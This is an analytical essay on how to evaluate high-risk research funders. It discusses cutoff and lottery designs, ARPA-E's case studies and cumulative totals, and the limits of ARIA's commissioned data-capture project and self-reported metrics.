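Suppose a funder ranks ten applicants and has money for two. The second and third may be almost equally good, but only the second gets the award. Across hundreds of competitions, the average difference in later results between applicants just above and just below the funding cutoff estimates the effect of the award. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It accounts for unrecorded traits, as long as they don't change abruptly at the cutoff.

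*Financing Innovation* (Howell 2017) used this design to study Energy Department grants to small businesses. An earlier version, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell 2014), describes the data, which cover 7,436 applicant firms, with rankings from 1995 onward. Three outside experts reviewed each application, and program officials then ranked the applicants in each competition. A separate office decided how many to fund. Because the officials did not know where the cutoff would fall, they could not place a favored applicant just above it. Competitions averaged about ten applicants and 1.7 awards.

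A first-phase grant of $150,000 raised a firm's chance of later receiving venture capital from 10 to 19 percent. More than two-thirds of the effect appeared within two years, early enough to observe in a five-year evaluation. The grants also tripled patenting within three years and raised the share of firms earning revenue from 52 to 63 percent.

Some award winners told GAO that ARPA-E's money served as a "stamp of approval" for investors. Howell found little sign of such an effect in the small-business program. A firm's rank did not predict its later success once she accounted for whether it had won, so investors would have learned little from the award. She concluded that the money mainly helped firms build prototypes that showed investors the technology worked.

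In a later summary, NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell reported that the larger second-phase grants, worth about $1 million, had no measurable effect except a small increase in citation-weighted patents. Almost 40 percent of first-phase winners had not applied for one. An evaluator who pooled the two phases would have missed the difference between their effects.

These results show that small public grants can help energy startups, but they don't test the ARPA model. The department paid first-phase winners a lump sum and did not monitor how they spent it, so no program manager was steering the work. A cutoff study also measures the effect only on applicants near the line, so it will miss an agency's value if that value comes mostly from a few proposals its managers would always have funded.

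### Why discretion removes the cutoff

A cutoff study works only if awards depend mainly on which side of the cutoff applicants fall. *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training*, a study of NIH fellowships, found that institutes also considered their current research priorities, so good scores did not guarantee an award. Ginther and Heggeness (2020), in *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding*, warned that the design does not suit many ways of funding science. They also found that NIH's peer reviewers predicted good research and later independence better than officials using discretion did, although choosing trainees is a different task from designing a technology program.

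Researchers can't use the usual regression discontinuity design to evaluate ARPA-E because its managers so often overrode the scores. They can sometimes use a cutoff that only changes the odds of funding, but those odds must still jump at a particular score, and nothing in ARPA-E's procedure would have caused such a jump.

Discretion does not necessarily prevent this kind of comparison. The officials in Howell's study also used judgment to rank applicants, but the comparison was possible because they recorded a full ranking and someone else chose the number of awards. An ARPA-style agency could do the same by having each program manager submit a ranked list before the director decides how many projects to fund.

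This would give managers somewhat less freedom, because a manager who wants a spread of approaches can't rank each proposal in isolation. A manager could instead choose most of the portfolio freely and rank only the candidates for the last few places. An agency with eight programs would then have only a handful of close comparisons, so a reliable answer would require many years of data or several agencies sharing theirs.

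With enough competitions, evaluators can also use cutoffs to compare ways of funding. The US Air Force ran some small-business competitions that specified the technology it wanted and others that let firms propose their own ideas. *Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues) compared firms on either side of the cutoff in both kinds of competition and found that open awards led to more adoption of new technologies by the military. An agency that runs both open calls and focused programs, as ARPA-E does, could make the same comparison.

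A sudden budget increase can provide another comparison. After the 2009 stimulus, one NIH institute funded 165 grants that had scored below its usual cutoff, alongside 458 that had met it. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) cites a study by Danthi and colleagues that found no clear difference in citation impact per dollar between the two groups. This comparison can inform where to set the cutoff, but it can't show whether the grants made a difference, because every project in it received money.

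### Drawing lots

Random allocation removes the selection problem, because winners and losers differ only by chance. Most funders that use it first remove weak applications and then draw lots among the rest. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) lists the European Research Council, the Volkswagen Foundation and the Health Research Council of New Zealand among these funders. The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, extended its trial of random allocation in 2025. About 60 percent of its applicants pass the quality check and enter the draw.

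The main objection to choosing proposals by lottery is that a clearly better proposal can lose to a worse one that also passed screening. A funder can limit this by randomizing only among proposals that reviewers can't reliably rank, which are often numerous. Wang cites an Australian analysis in which 59 percent of 620 funded grants would sometimes have lost if different reviewers had scored them. In an ARPA-style agency, a manager could fund the clear favorites, reject the clear failures and draw lots for the remaining places. The comparison would then measure the effect of funding only on borderline projects, and not on the favorites, where managers most need the freedom to choose.

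A lottery also needs many entrants to show whether funding made a difference. According to Oxford's Health Economics Research Centre, a trial based on the New Zealand lottery followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. The winners published 0.95 times as many papers as the losers, with an uncertainty interval of 0.67 to 1.39. The investigators called the result inconclusive and described the trial as a proof of concept.

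Suppose an award raises a team's chance of attracting venture capital from 10 to 19 percent, as in Howell's result. A lottery would need about 240 winners and 240 losers to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this effect. With 30 of each, it would detect the effect only about one time in six. ARPA-E selected only about 380 proposals for its focused programs between 2009 and 2015, and most of them were probably not borderline. A single young agency is therefore unlikely to get a clear answer from a lottery within five years, unless it studies a more common outcome than venture funding.

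Randomization can also change who applies. The British Academy's applications rose by about 70 percent after it introduced the lottery, from around 600 to more than 1,100 in the latest round. Later applicants may therefore differ from earlier ones, so an evaluator should compare winners and losers within the same round. Same-round comparisons matter even more in a field that changes as fast as AI.

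The newest evidence on rejected work comes from Wang's study of 10,625 papers that a computer science conference rejected between 2017 and 2024, many of which researchers later cited. Wang tested the idea behind a "golden ticket", which lets one enthusiastic reviewer rescue a proposal that the rest of a panel would reject. Papers with one unusually high score did about as well as papers drawn at random, and ranked 7.75 percentile points lower in citations than papers with the best average scores.

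This weakens one defense of discretion, since ARPA-E's managers favored proposals with at least one high score. But one high score is not the same as a manager's considered judgment, and Wang measured average citations, which could hide a few exceptional successes. The National Science Foundation, which announced an Office of Metascience in September 2026, has proposed trials of golden tickets in its 2027 budget request. These trials could provide better evidence if the agency randomly assigned some programs to use the tickets.

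### What to record from the first call

An agency that wants to make any of these comparisons has to start collecting data before it announces its first winners. It should keep every application, including short concept papers, with permanent identifiers for the organization and lead researcher. It should also record each applicant's patents, papers and funding on the day of application, because evaluators who reconstruct them later have to guess which came before the award. Goldstein and colleagues had to count all money raised by the end of 2009 as pre-award funding, even though ARPA-E had announced some awards that October and investors might already have reacted.

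The reason for each rejection matters as much as the score, because an applicant rejected only because the money ran out is a much better comparison than one whose idea violated basic physics. Managers should therefore record near misses when they make their decisions, and submit any ranking before they know how many awards they can make. If the agency chooses by lottery, it should keep the list of entrants as well as the result.

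The agency should ask on its application form for permission to follow losing applicants for as long as it follows winners. Evaluators can find many later patents, papers and investments in public sources, but they will need short surveys to learn whether a rejected team dropped its idea, delayed it or found other money. The agency should also record companies that grow out of rejected university projects, to answer the objection ARPA-E raised in 2020, and it should link repeat applications. The battery company 24M, for example, lost in one ARPA-E call and won in another, so an evaluator who left it among the rejected applicants would credit the unfunded group with work that ARPA-E had paid for.

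Outside researchers also need a lawful way to use these records. The Energy Department never publishes the names of losing small-business applicants, and Howell could use them only because she worked there as an unpaid employee. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, recommends that research agencies set up evaluation units with access to applications, review scores and results, under rules that protect privacy. Good records can remain useful for decades. Clancy's *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?* describes how four economists used 27 years of NIH review scores to identify the grants that a smaller budget would have eliminated, then looked for new drugs linked to them.

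## Whether ARPA-E's early signs predicted later results

Patents, private investment and met milestones are useful early evidence only if projects that have them later do better than projects that lack them. In 2017 the National Academies committee labeled ten of ARPA-E's projects by how well they seemed to be doing, and an evaluator can compare those labels with the projects' later results.

### Ten projects and their labels

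The committee chose the ten projects to cover open and focused calls and several kinds of organization. The National Academies defined a "success" as a project that had received private follow-on funding and had either reached the energy market or, in the opinion of the committee or ARPA-E, seemed likely to. A "cancelled" project had ended early because it was missing its goals. An "other" project had advanced knowledge but had little or no direct success in the energy market.

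| Project | Label in 2017 | Early evidence | Latest recorded result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1366 Technologies, solar wafers | Success | Over $50 million raised, a committed buyer | Merged in 2021, cancelled a wafer factory in 2024, working on a different solar material in 2026 |
| Foro Energy, laser drilling | Success | 17 patents crediting ARPA-E, signed contracts | By 2017, selling laser tools for closing old wells; hard-rock drilling unproven |
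| 24M, batteries | Success | 3 patents, $50 million raised | By 2017, developing cells for the power grid |
| Harvard, slippery coatings (SLIPS) | Success | More than 10 papers, a start-up with $3 million | By 2017, start-up developing coatings for ship hulls |
| Smart Wires, grid control | Success | 21-month field test, $30.8 million raised | By 2017, working with utilities and scaling up production |
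| General Electric, magnetic components | Cancelled | Costs about twice the estimate | Ended in 2012 |
| Agrivida, energy crops | Other | About $40 million raised after the award | By 2017, had moved to animal nutrition |
| Ceres, energy crops | Other | Stock-market listing in 2012 | By 2017, had left energy crops and been sold to Land O'Lakes |
| HRL Laboratories, transistors | Other | Two weak partners removed, no manufacturer | Award due to end in March 2017 |
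| Stanford, cooling panels | Other | Technical target met, a paper in *Nature* | By 2017, adapting the panels to cool water for air conditioning |

Only the entry for 1366 runs to 2026. Agrivida and Ceres had already left the energy market when the committee labeled them, so their labels were not predictions. The remaining entries stop in 2017 or earlier, so checking their labels would require adding each project's later products, sales or closure.

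The labels also depended on how the committee treated a change of market. Foro set out to drill through hard rock for geothermal energy, but by the end of its award it was concentrating on closing old oil and gas wells. The National Academies called its achievement so far "more evolutionary than revolutionary" but still counted it as a success. Agrivida lost that label after moving from biofuels to animal nutrition. This difference makes sense if success means sales in the energy sector, since Foro's customers were still energy companies, but less sense if it means lower emissions or imports, the goals Congress set.

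### What happened to 1366 Technologies

In 2017, 1366 Technologies had almost everything an evaluator might look for. It made silicon wafers, the thin slices used in most solar cells, directly from molten silicon instead of sawing them from a block, which turns half the silicon to dust. ARPA-E estimated that this could cut the cost of a wafer by 80 percent. The company was running a demonstration line and had announced a factory in New York State with an initial capacity of 250 megawatts a year. The manufacturer Hanwha Q Cells had agreed to buy 700 megawatts over the first five years, more than half of the factory's output at that capacity. The National Academies judged the company "well on its way" to success and noted that it had kept to its original mission.

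In June 2021, 1366 merged with Hunt Perovskite Technologies to form CubicPV (pv magazine, 2021). The new company planned to make more efficient solar cells by stacking perovskites, light-absorbing crystals that can be printed in thin layers, on 1366's wafers. Investors including First Solar and Breakthrough Energy Ventures put in $25 million, according to Perovskite-Info's *CubicPV*. CubicPV then planned a 10-gigawatt wafer factory in the United States, 40 times the initial size of the New York plant, but cancelled it in February 2024.

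CubicPV has since concentrated on perovskites. In 2025 its chief technology officer told NREL, a US government energy laboratory, that the next steps were to show that its modules last outdoors and to make larger ones. BriefGlance's *CubicPV's Solar Tech Shines with TIME Award Amid Strategic Pivot* (2026), a weaker source, reports a certified efficiency of 24 percent for a perovskite-only module and attributes the cancelled factory to economic challenges. Fourteen years after ARPA-E's funding ended, the company survives and does respected research, but the wafers ARPA-E paid for have not transformed solar manufacturing.

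The early evidence correctly showed that the wafers worked, that investors believed in them and that a customer wanted them. Meanwhile, as Grist reported, Chinese investment in manufacturing made ordinary solar panels and batteries far cheaper. The cheap solar power that ARPA-E had wanted from 1366 came mostly from elsewhere. In 2017, none of the usual counts would have warned an evaluator of this, but a regularly updated comparison of 1366's expected costs with its competitors' falling prices might have.

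Patent and paper counts would have misled an evaluator in the opposite direction, because both were zero for what was in 2017 one of ARPA-E's most promising projects. The project produced no patents because it demonstrated inventions that 1366 had already patented, and the company published no results.

### Investors' mistakes

Private funding was also a misleading early sign for Agrivida. In February 2013 the Energy Department listed the company among the ARPA-E projects that had attracted private investment, according to CleanTechnica's *17 ARPA-E Projects Have Pulled In $450 Million In Private Funding* (2013). ARPA-E later gave Agrivida more money for field trials, which produced the data that prospective partners had asked for, but no significant market developed. Agrivida also told the committee that ARPA-E's award had not played a significant role in its fundraising.

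Ceres raised $65 million on the stock market in February 2012, less than it had planned, according to Greentech Media's *ARPA-E’s Success Stories Gained $625M in Private Sector Buy-In*, and it credited ARPA-E with helping. The demand for biofuel crops that investors expected never developed. Natron Energy, which developed sodium-ion batteries with an ARPA-E grant, announced a $1.4 billion factory in North Carolina in 2024 but could not find investors for it, and the company closed in 2025. Grist blames the closure partly on Donald Trump's reelection, which reduced private interest in electric vehicles.

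The timing of an investment also affects what it shows. The National Academies say in one place that 24M received $10 million from two venture capital firms just after winning its award, and in another that its first $10 million came after the award had ended. If the earlier date is right, the investors were responding to ARPA-E's choice and the company's reputation, since the project had no results yet, whereas by the later date they had three years of research to examine. An evaluator who uses follow-on funding as a leading indicator should therefore record what the team had demonstrated when the money arrived.

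Private follow-on funding can be a useful predictor of success even if most projects that receive it fail. Suppose that ten of ARPA-E's first 475 projects eventually transform a market, and that five of those ten were among the 45 with private funding by early 2016. The success rate would be 11 percent for projects with private funding (5 out of 45) and about 1.2 percent for the rest (5 out of 430), so projects with private funding would be more than nine times as likely to succeed. An agency could sensibly use such a signal to decide which projects to watch, but it would be a mistake to use it to decide which to end, because half of the successful projects would have had no private funding.

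### What ten chosen cases can show

The ten case studies can't supply the real numbers for this calculation because the committee did not choose them to be representative. It labeled half of them successes, while only about a tenth of all projects had private follow-on funding. A success rate calculated from the ten would therefore be a poor guide to the other 465.

Ten cases are also too few for a convincing test of the labels. Suppose an evaluator traced all ten to 2026 and found that five had done well. If the labels were worthless, the chance that those five would be exactly the five labeled successes is 1 in 252, but the chance that they would include at least four of the labeled successes is 26 in 252, or about 10 percent. Even good labels would therefore be hard to distinguish from luck if one labeled success did badly and one of the other cases did well.

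Cases are better at showing how a prediction can fail. The histories of 1366 and Agrivida show that a working technology with a committed buyer can lose to cheaper competitors, and that a successful field trial can't create a market. An evaluator can look for both risks in other projects. The committee warned of a similar risk for HRL's transistor, which it said had little chance of success without a partner that could manufacture it. Such a warning is easier to test later than a label because it is clear what would prove it wrong.

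The committee also made a more testable prediction about electricity storage. It thought it "quite possible" that more of the 20 storage projects with follow-on funding would lead to products within five years. An evaluator could check this by counting the products from those projects by 2022 and comparing them with the products from the other 43. An evaluator could also compare the 17 projects with private investors that the Energy Department listed in 2013 with unlisted projects from the same calls.

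### Successes that came later

Early indicators can also miss later successes. Solid Power, a battery company that grew out of the University of Colorado, received its ARPA-E funding through the RANGE program in 2013. According to AAU, it later attracted investment from Ford and BMW and went public in 2021. But in 2017 the committee singled out two older programs, BEEST and GRIDS, rather than RANGE, as the most productive in new companies and follow-on funding. RANGE project budgets also averaged only about $2.1 million, a third of the BEEST average. An official who had used the early counts to choose between battery programs might have cut RANGE, partly because it was the youngest.

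Nuclear fusion may be another late success. ARPA-E began funding unconventional approaches in 2014 through its ALPHA program, when fusion was far from the mainstream of energy investment. ARPA-E (2026) lists Zap Energy, Realta Fusion, Thea Energy and Type One Energy among the results of its fusion work and reports that its fusion companies and other teams have raised more than $1.5 billion in private money. That money is still follow-on funding, the same kind of evidence that once favored 1366. Fusion will count as an outcome only when it supplies power, and the second National Academies committee listed it among the problems whose solutions could be decades away.

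None of these is a proven case of a project that looked weak in 2017 and later did well. The first committee published individual verdicts on only ten projects, which did not include Solid Power or the fusion companies. Advocates and agencies also pick their examples after the companies have succeeded, so the examples can't show how many similar projects failed. A fair search for late successes would start with projects that looked weak at the time, such as those that ended with a red rating or without any paper, patent or investor, and follow all of them.

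The Stanford cooling project would be worth following. Its panel radiated heat into space and became colder than the surrounding air in full sunlight, which many engineers had thought impossible. The team met its target of a 5°C drop, but the committee could not see an affordable use and thought the device might "end up as just a curiosity". Other groups were already proposing similar methods for cooling power plants. If one of those succeeds, the benefit will appear in another team's record, and Stanford's will still show little market success.

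An evaluation of ARPA-E's geothermal awards would have reached different results depending on when it was done. Foro received its award for geothermal drilling in 2010 and turned to other uses. A review in 2017 would have missed Fervo, which received ARPA-E support from 2019. Grist describes Fervo as the most notable of the companies working on round-the-clock clean power, and it went public in 2026 after successful demonstrations.

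### Totals that can only rise

ARPA-E publicly makes its case mainly by citing running totals. The figures below come from CleanTechnica, Greentech Media, the National Academies, Daily Energy Insider, an ARPA-E fact sheet, AAU (2025), AAU's 2026 update and C3 Solutions.

| Date | Private follow-on funding | New companies |
|---|---|---|
| February 2013 | $450 million | not given |
| 2014 | $625 million | not given |
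| Early 2016 | $1.25 billion | 36 |
| 2017 | $1.8 billion | 56 |
| January 2024 | $11.8 billion | 150 |
| May 2025 | nearly $15 billion | 167 |
| March 2026 | nearly $15.2 billion | 173 |
| September 2026 | nearly $20 billion | 181 |

By September 2026 ARPA-E had funded more than 1,750 projects. AAU's 2025 count includes 34 "exits" (mergers, acquisitions and stock-market listings) worth more than $22.2 billion in total.

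The latest funding figure is uncertain. In covering the National Academies' 2026 evaluation, Grist reported more than $20 billion in additional funding, while Hiar reported $15.2 billion from private equity investors. They may have been counting different kinds of funding.

A more basic problem is that these totals never go down. The money that 1366 raised for its wafers still counts, even though CubicPV cancelled its factory. A company that closes, as Natron did, still counts as one that ARPA-E helped. An exit keeps its value from the day of the sale or listing, whatever happens to the share price afterward. A sale counts as an exit even if the buyer wanted the company for something other than energy.

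ARPA-E's totals would have kept growing even if it had made no awards after 2017, because the 580 teams it had already funded would still have raised money, filed patents and sold companies. A rising total therefore can't show whether the agency's recent choices are good or whether it is improving.

Better measures would be able to fall as well as rise. An evaluator could group projects by award year and, ten years later, report what share of the new companies still operate and what share sell a product based on the funded work. For example, 36 companies had formed by early 2016, and the number of those still operating in 2026 would be more informative than the rise from 36 to 181. Comparing groups at the same age would also show whether newer awards are doing better than older ones.

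In January 2026, ARPA-E's acting director, Jennifer Gerbi, described the return on investment differently, pointing to "technologies that exist now that didn't exist before that are moving forward" (Bennet 2026, *ARPA-E Acting Director Jennifer Gerbi Discusses High-Risk, High-Reward Investments*). Almost any active research funder could meet that standard.

### The framework ARPA-E was asked to build

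The 2017 committee had anticipated this problem. It found that ARPA-E tracked its projects' milestones more thoroughly than what happened outside the agency. The National Academies recommended a framework that would link project records to program goals, then to observable results such as products and patents, and finally to the aims Congress had set.

The framework would also follow funded teams for at least ten years after their awards ended, "and very likely longer". One reason was that a technology can reach the market through a company that bought or licensed it, which a record of only the original team would miss. The history of 1366 supports the committee's preference for a longer period. Its award ended in June 2012, so a ten-year record would have closed in June 2022, a year after the merger and its new investment but 20 months before the factory cancellation. HRL's award was due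 to end in March 2017, so even the ten-year minimum has not yet passed.

In September 2016, before the committee reported, ARPA-E created and filled the post of senior technical advisor for impact and assessment. It has continued to publish its totals since then, and it published impact sheets for selected projects until 2020. Its January 2024 fact sheet lists new companies, licenses, patents and private funding under the heading "impact", but by the committee's reasoning these are intermediate results. Neither the impact sheets nor the totals amount to the framework the committee described, because they don't follow every project or connect its results to emissions, imports or efficiency.

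The second National Academies evaluation, published in August 2026, is the main independent assessment since then. Its statement of task included ARPA-E's own evaluation methods. The committee asked for better measurement of broader impacts, which suggests that the framework was at best incomplete nine years after the recommendation. According to Lowry, the committee also asked for performance measures that reward risk-taking.

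ARPA-E paid for the evaluation, and the National Academies disclosed that two committee members had conflicts of interest. One advised a firm that invests in clean-energy companies, including some funded by ARPA-E, and the other managed laboratory staff who were receiving ARPA-E funding. The National Academies said it could not find equally qualified people without conflicts. These ties don't invalidate the findings, but they are a reason to give more weight to those that outsiders can check.

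The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Additional Action Would Assist the Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2026) concluded that ARPA-E needed to do more to fulfill its U.S. manufacturing requirement. Follow-on funding can't measure this because it counts foreign and American investment equally. 24M, for example, failed to attract a large American company as an investor and turned to two Japanese companies and one from Thailand.

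The 2026 committee found that companies selected for an award saw their patents and follow-on funding increase in later years compared with applicants that ARPA-E had turned down. This is stronger evidence than a running total, although part of the difference may be a selection effect. It doesn't show that patents and investment lead to cleaner or cheaper energy. The companies 1366, Agrivida and Ceres all attracted investors without delivering either.

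## How ARIA is being evaluated

ARIA is young enough to avoid the gaps that evaluators later found in ARPA-E's records. In June 2025, eleven months after its first program projects began, it sought bids for a "Data Capture project", and in September it hired an outside firm, apparently for this work. The project should produce useful evidence, but it is narrower than the term "independent evaluation" suggests, because ARIA drafted the questions, kept control of the data and reserved the final report for its own use.

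### What ARIA has commissioned

In its June *Request for Proposal* (2025), ARIA asked for a contractor to carry out about 149 interviews, analyze them and write a report. ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2025), a quarterly list of its contracts, shows that Technopolis Limited, a consultancy specializing in research and innovation policy, won a competition for "qualitative data collection and analysis". The contract began on 1 September 2025, ran for four months and cost £79,780. The list does not link this contract to the June request, but the two are almost certainly the same project because their descriptions, lengths and timing match closely.

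ARIA said the data would feed into "the longer-term evaluation of our work", but gave no design, budget or reporting date for that evaluation. The Technopolis contract should have ended around the start of 2026. ARIA wanted the report for internal use only, so outsiders can't check its findings. ARIA does not mention the project in its account of its 2025–26 performance.

ARIA planned to repeat the survey every year and could extend the contract by up to two years. Its *Procurement Pipeline* (2026), which covers January to March 2026, lists neither a new evaluation contract nor an extension for Technopolis. The list includes any amendment worth more than half of a contract's original value, so a full repeat at the same price would have appeared if ARIA had signed it in those months, though ARIA could have signed one later.

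For comparison, DSIT, the department that sponsors ARIA, agreed in September 2024 to pay the research company Ipsos £374,531.79 for an evaluation, according to Contracts Finder (2024). BidStats' *AISI Monitoring and Evaluation Scoping study* (2024) describes what appears to be the same contract, for evaluating the government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). Ipsos was to propose several priced designs and then carry one out, with elements of both impact and process evaluation. ARIA's contract cost less than a quarter as much and did not include an impact evaluation.

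### The design, step by step

An evaluation normally starts from a theory of change. ARIA did not set one out in its request, but it asked for early signs of results in "capabilities, communities and capital". Pippy James, then ARIA's chief product officer, described the same measures in *Amid funding discord, how will we know if Aria is hitting the right notes?* (Grove, 2026). These measures suggest a chain in which ARIA brings together researchers who would not otherwise meet, the researchers develop new technical capabilities, and investors pay to turn those capabilities into products that change people's lives. The last step is the least certain, as the history of 1366 Technologies showed.

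The next step is a baseline, a measurement taken before the funding could have had any effect. ARIA started too late to get one from interviews. A team whose project began in July 2024 would have been 14 months into its work when the Technopolis contract began. Later surveys can therefore show how teams have changed since late 2025, but not since before ARIA funded them. Evaluators could reconstruct part of the baseline from the teams' applications and from public records of their earlier papers, patents and investment.

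ARIA then planned to collect data from four groups:

- 120 funded research teams, which it calls "Creators"
- nine Activation Partners, organizations that help ARIA's research reach users
- eight program directors
- 12 other directors and heads of function

Each interview would last about an hour and follow a questionnaire, with room for other questions. The contractor would combine the answers with the quarterly reports that teams and partners already sent ARIA, which would reduce their paperwork. ARIA wanted all the interviews done in about six weeks, or roughly 25 a week. The contract price comes to about £535 per interview, including the analysis and the report.

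ARIA was funding nearly 200 teams at the time, so the 120 were only about 60 percent of them. ARIA did not explain how it arrived at the 120. The omission would do little harm if the missing teams had only just started, but it would make the results look better than they were if those teams' projects were going badly.

Finally, the contractor would compare the groups' answers, look for leading indicators and write six to eight case studies. Comparing funded teams with Activation Partners might show that they disagree about how well ARIA works, but it can't show what would have happened without ARIA, because both groups work with it. The request included no rejected applicants or similar unfunded teams.

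ARIA could have added rejected applicants cheaply, since interviews with 60 teams that narrowly missed an award would have cost about £32,000, at £535 each. If 18 of the 60 had gone ahead with much the same project using other money, the evaluator could have estimated that about 30 percent of similar funded projects would have happened anyway, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 20 to 43 percent. This estimate would be rough, and the winners may have been better placed to find other money, but the evaluator can't make even a rough estimate from interviews with the winners alone.

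Rejected teams may not want to help, since ARIA tells applicants that it can't give feedback on unsuccessful proposals. Offering feedback in return for an interview might persuade some of them.

### Compared with the 2017 study of ARPA-E

ARIA's project fills some of the gaps in the National Academies' 2017 study of ARPA-E but leaves others open.

| | ARPA-E study, 2017 | ARIA's data capture, 2025 |
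|---|---|---|
| Age of agency | Six years of operation when assessed | Under three years |
| Interviews | 15 listed insiders, plus funded researchers for the case studies | About 149 planned, including 120 funded teams |
| Rejected applicants | Consultants analyzed their applications, but the interview list had none | Not included |
| Repetition | One review, with a second nine years later | Annual survey planned |
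| Case studies | Ten, not chosen to be representative | Six to eight, also meant for publicity |
| Publication | Full report | Internal report |

The biggest improvement is that the contractor would ask many funded teams about the same themes. The 2017 committee could report that some awardees found ARPA-E's commercialization advice unhelpful, but not how common this view was. ARIA should be able to say what share of its teams hold such a view and whether that share is growing.

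The biggest omission is selection records, which ARPA-E shared with the 2017 study's consultants. ARIA offered its contractor the quarterly reports but did not mention applications or scores. ARIA uses outside reviewers, so it should have the records for a similar analysis. Without access to them, an evaluator would have to rely on program directors' own accounts of how they choose projects.

### How ARIA describes its own success

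ARIA's *Corporate Plan 2025* (2025) sets a demanding test: "our success will be measured by the lives transformed by ARIA's work". The agency expects this to take about a decade, so for now its annual reports mostly describe its growth. The figures below come from its *Annual Report + Accounts 2024–25* (2025) and *Annual Report + Accounts 2025—26* (2026).

| | Year to March 2025 | Year to March 2026 |
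|---|---|---|
| Programs approved so far | 7 | 15 |
| Total spending | £30.7 million | £152.3 million |
| Research spending | £16.5 million | £128.5 million |
| Funding agreements at year end | £295.0 million | £514.1 million |
| Share of new funding going to companies | 43.4% | 21.4% |
| Share of new funding going abroad | 9.9% | 14.6% |

These figures show that ARIA can hire people, design programs and sign contracts, which is an achievement for a new public body, but not whether it chose good research. In 2025 its chair, Matt Clifford, proposed two tests: whether ARIA had attracted exceptional people and whether the first signs of impact were visible. He answered both with "a resounding yes". For impact, he pointed mainly to the launch of seven programs and the choice of Activation Partners, both of which an agency could have done while funding poor research.

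ARIA's formal targets for 2025–26 also measured activity. ARIA aimed to open calls for seven new programs and opened eight. It answered 96 percent of teams' quarterly reports within 30 working days. To its credit, it also reported targets it had missed. Only six of the eight new programs met ARIA's goal for gender diversity during their design, and only three met the goal for geographical diversity.

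ARIA's most promising change that year was to start evaluating every program annually, to judge the strength of its portfolio and decide where to invest. It also created benchmarks for projects' progress and speed. ARIA has good reason to do this, since it now lists "portfolio management too passive" among its three main strategic risks. In a note to potential suppliers, ARIA (2026) also said it needs a better view across its whole portfolio.

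ARIA's internal auditors, Forvis Mazars, gave the controls for monitoring programs their highest rating that year. The rating is consistent with the agency's own worry, because an auditor can confirm that program directors review every project on time without knowing whether they act on what they find.

ARIA's accounts offer a rough check on whether program directors stop projects. The agency had £295 million of agreements in March 2025 and signed another £221 million over the following year, for a total of £516 million. It reported £514.1 million still active in March 2026. So agreements that ended or shrank can account for only about £2 million, unless increases to other projects offset larger cuts or ARIA still counts some finished agreements as active. Few cancellations would be normal when most projects are less than two years old, but ARIA describes stopping work as central to its method.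 Its performance report does not give the number of projects it has stopped.

ARIA also spent £31.7 million less than its authorized limit for the year. It says it doesn't try to spend up to the limit because it adjusts funding as evidence emerges. An evaluator should ask how much of the gap came from these adjustments and how much from contracts that started late.

### Follow-on money and new companies

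ARIA's performance report gives no total for follow-on funding, but it includes figures for some Activation Partners. The investment firm Fifty Years trained 86 scientists and engineers, who started 26 companies that raised more than £7.5 million, an average of roughly £290,000. Research fellows at Cambridge NeuroWorks, a neurotechnology program, secured more than £2.4 million. These sums total about £10 million, compared with the £61 million ARIA had contracted to pay its first partners. However, the contracts were largely meant to build networks and skills, which might take years to attract investment.

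The number of new companies depends on what ARIA counts. In July 2025 it credited its funding with eight new UK startups and seven UK subsidiaries of foreign firms. James told Grove that by February 2026 the figures were 15 new companies and nine UK headquarters. Five months later, the reported number of companies from Fifty Years alone was 26. ARIA may have left partners' companies out of the earlier figure, or many of the 26 may have formed since. Without a published definition, nobody can compare the totals from one year to the next.

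Selection is also a serious problem. More than 600 people applied to Encode, a fellowship that places AI researchers in British laboratories. Within four months, its first 18 fellows had released three software tools and started more than 20 partnerships with industry. ARIA could learn how much of this was due to the fellowship by tracking what the runners-up did.

ARIA's chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, made a more direct claim about additionality in the 2025–26 annual report. With engineering help from Amodo Design, an Activation Partner, one team took a battery for Arctic observation from concept to working prototype in three months. Fisher wrote that this could have taken up to four years under traditional funding and called it a "tenfold compression". Cutting four years to three months would be a sixteenfold reduction, so the two figures don't quite match. She didn't explain how ARIA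 estimated the time under traditional funding. A fair test would compare the project with similar prototypes supported by other funders.

In its *Activation Partners Request for Proposals* (2026), which offers £100 million over three years, ARIA says it wants to be able to conclude that without a partnership the work "may either never have happened or reached the real world". It plans quarterly reviews, a deeper review halfway through and agreed points for deciding whether to continue. These reviews would show whether partners met their milestones. To learn whether the work would have happened anyway, ARIA would also need to find out what became of the proposals it rejected.

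### The argument over accountability

At a hearing on the ARIA bill, Chi Onwurah, then a shadow minister, said there was "some confusion as to what ARIA is" (Parallel Parliament, 2021). She asked whether it should do cutting-edge research or turn existing research into products. The answer affects how to judge the agency, because new companies are reasonable evidence that it is turning research into products but poor evidence that it is doing cutting-edge research. ARIA has since chosen to do both, and Clifford expects its technologies to spread through startups, not government purchases.

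The government also warned that most of ARIA's programs might fail. Frontier Economics, a consultancy that evaluates innovation policy, quoted this warning in an early paper on the agency and asked, "How will we know if it works?" Ilan Gur, ARIA's first chief executive, said that short-term results could not show whether ARIA works. According to Grove, he argued that one breakthrough on the scale of ChatGPT or the weight-loss drug Ozempic would justify the whole investment.

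A test that ARIA can pass at any time but never fail can't help Parliament decide how much money to give the agency, even though Gur was right about short-term results. This matters more as ARIA's budget grows. Grove reports that the government has promised ARIA £1.2 billion over four years and that its annual spending is due to reach £400 million by 2030, while other British research funders have paused some grants.

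George Freeman, a former science minister who supported ARIA's creation, told Grove that it should answer to ministers and Parliament "on its strategy, criteria and performance". He wanted its chair and board to appear before the committees that oversee science and public spending, but opposed giving ministers control of its research. ARIA says it is already accountable to parliamentary committees. Committees can question ARIA about its strategy, but they can't estimate additionality from the answers. Freeman's proposal would work best if they had an independent evaluation to question ARIA about.

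Terence Kealey, a former university vice-chancellor and longtime critic of public research funding, has a more basic objection. He told Grove that the government had set up ARIA "without even an attempt at a cost-benefit model" and that its grants to companies might replace money the companies would have spent themselves. ARIA's accounts refer to an original business case, so the government did some planning, but that case may not have included a cost-benefit model. The share of ARIA's new funding that went to companies fell by half in 2025–26, but this doesn't show whether those companies would have paid for the research themselves. ARIA could ask them and check their answers against their research spending before and after the award.

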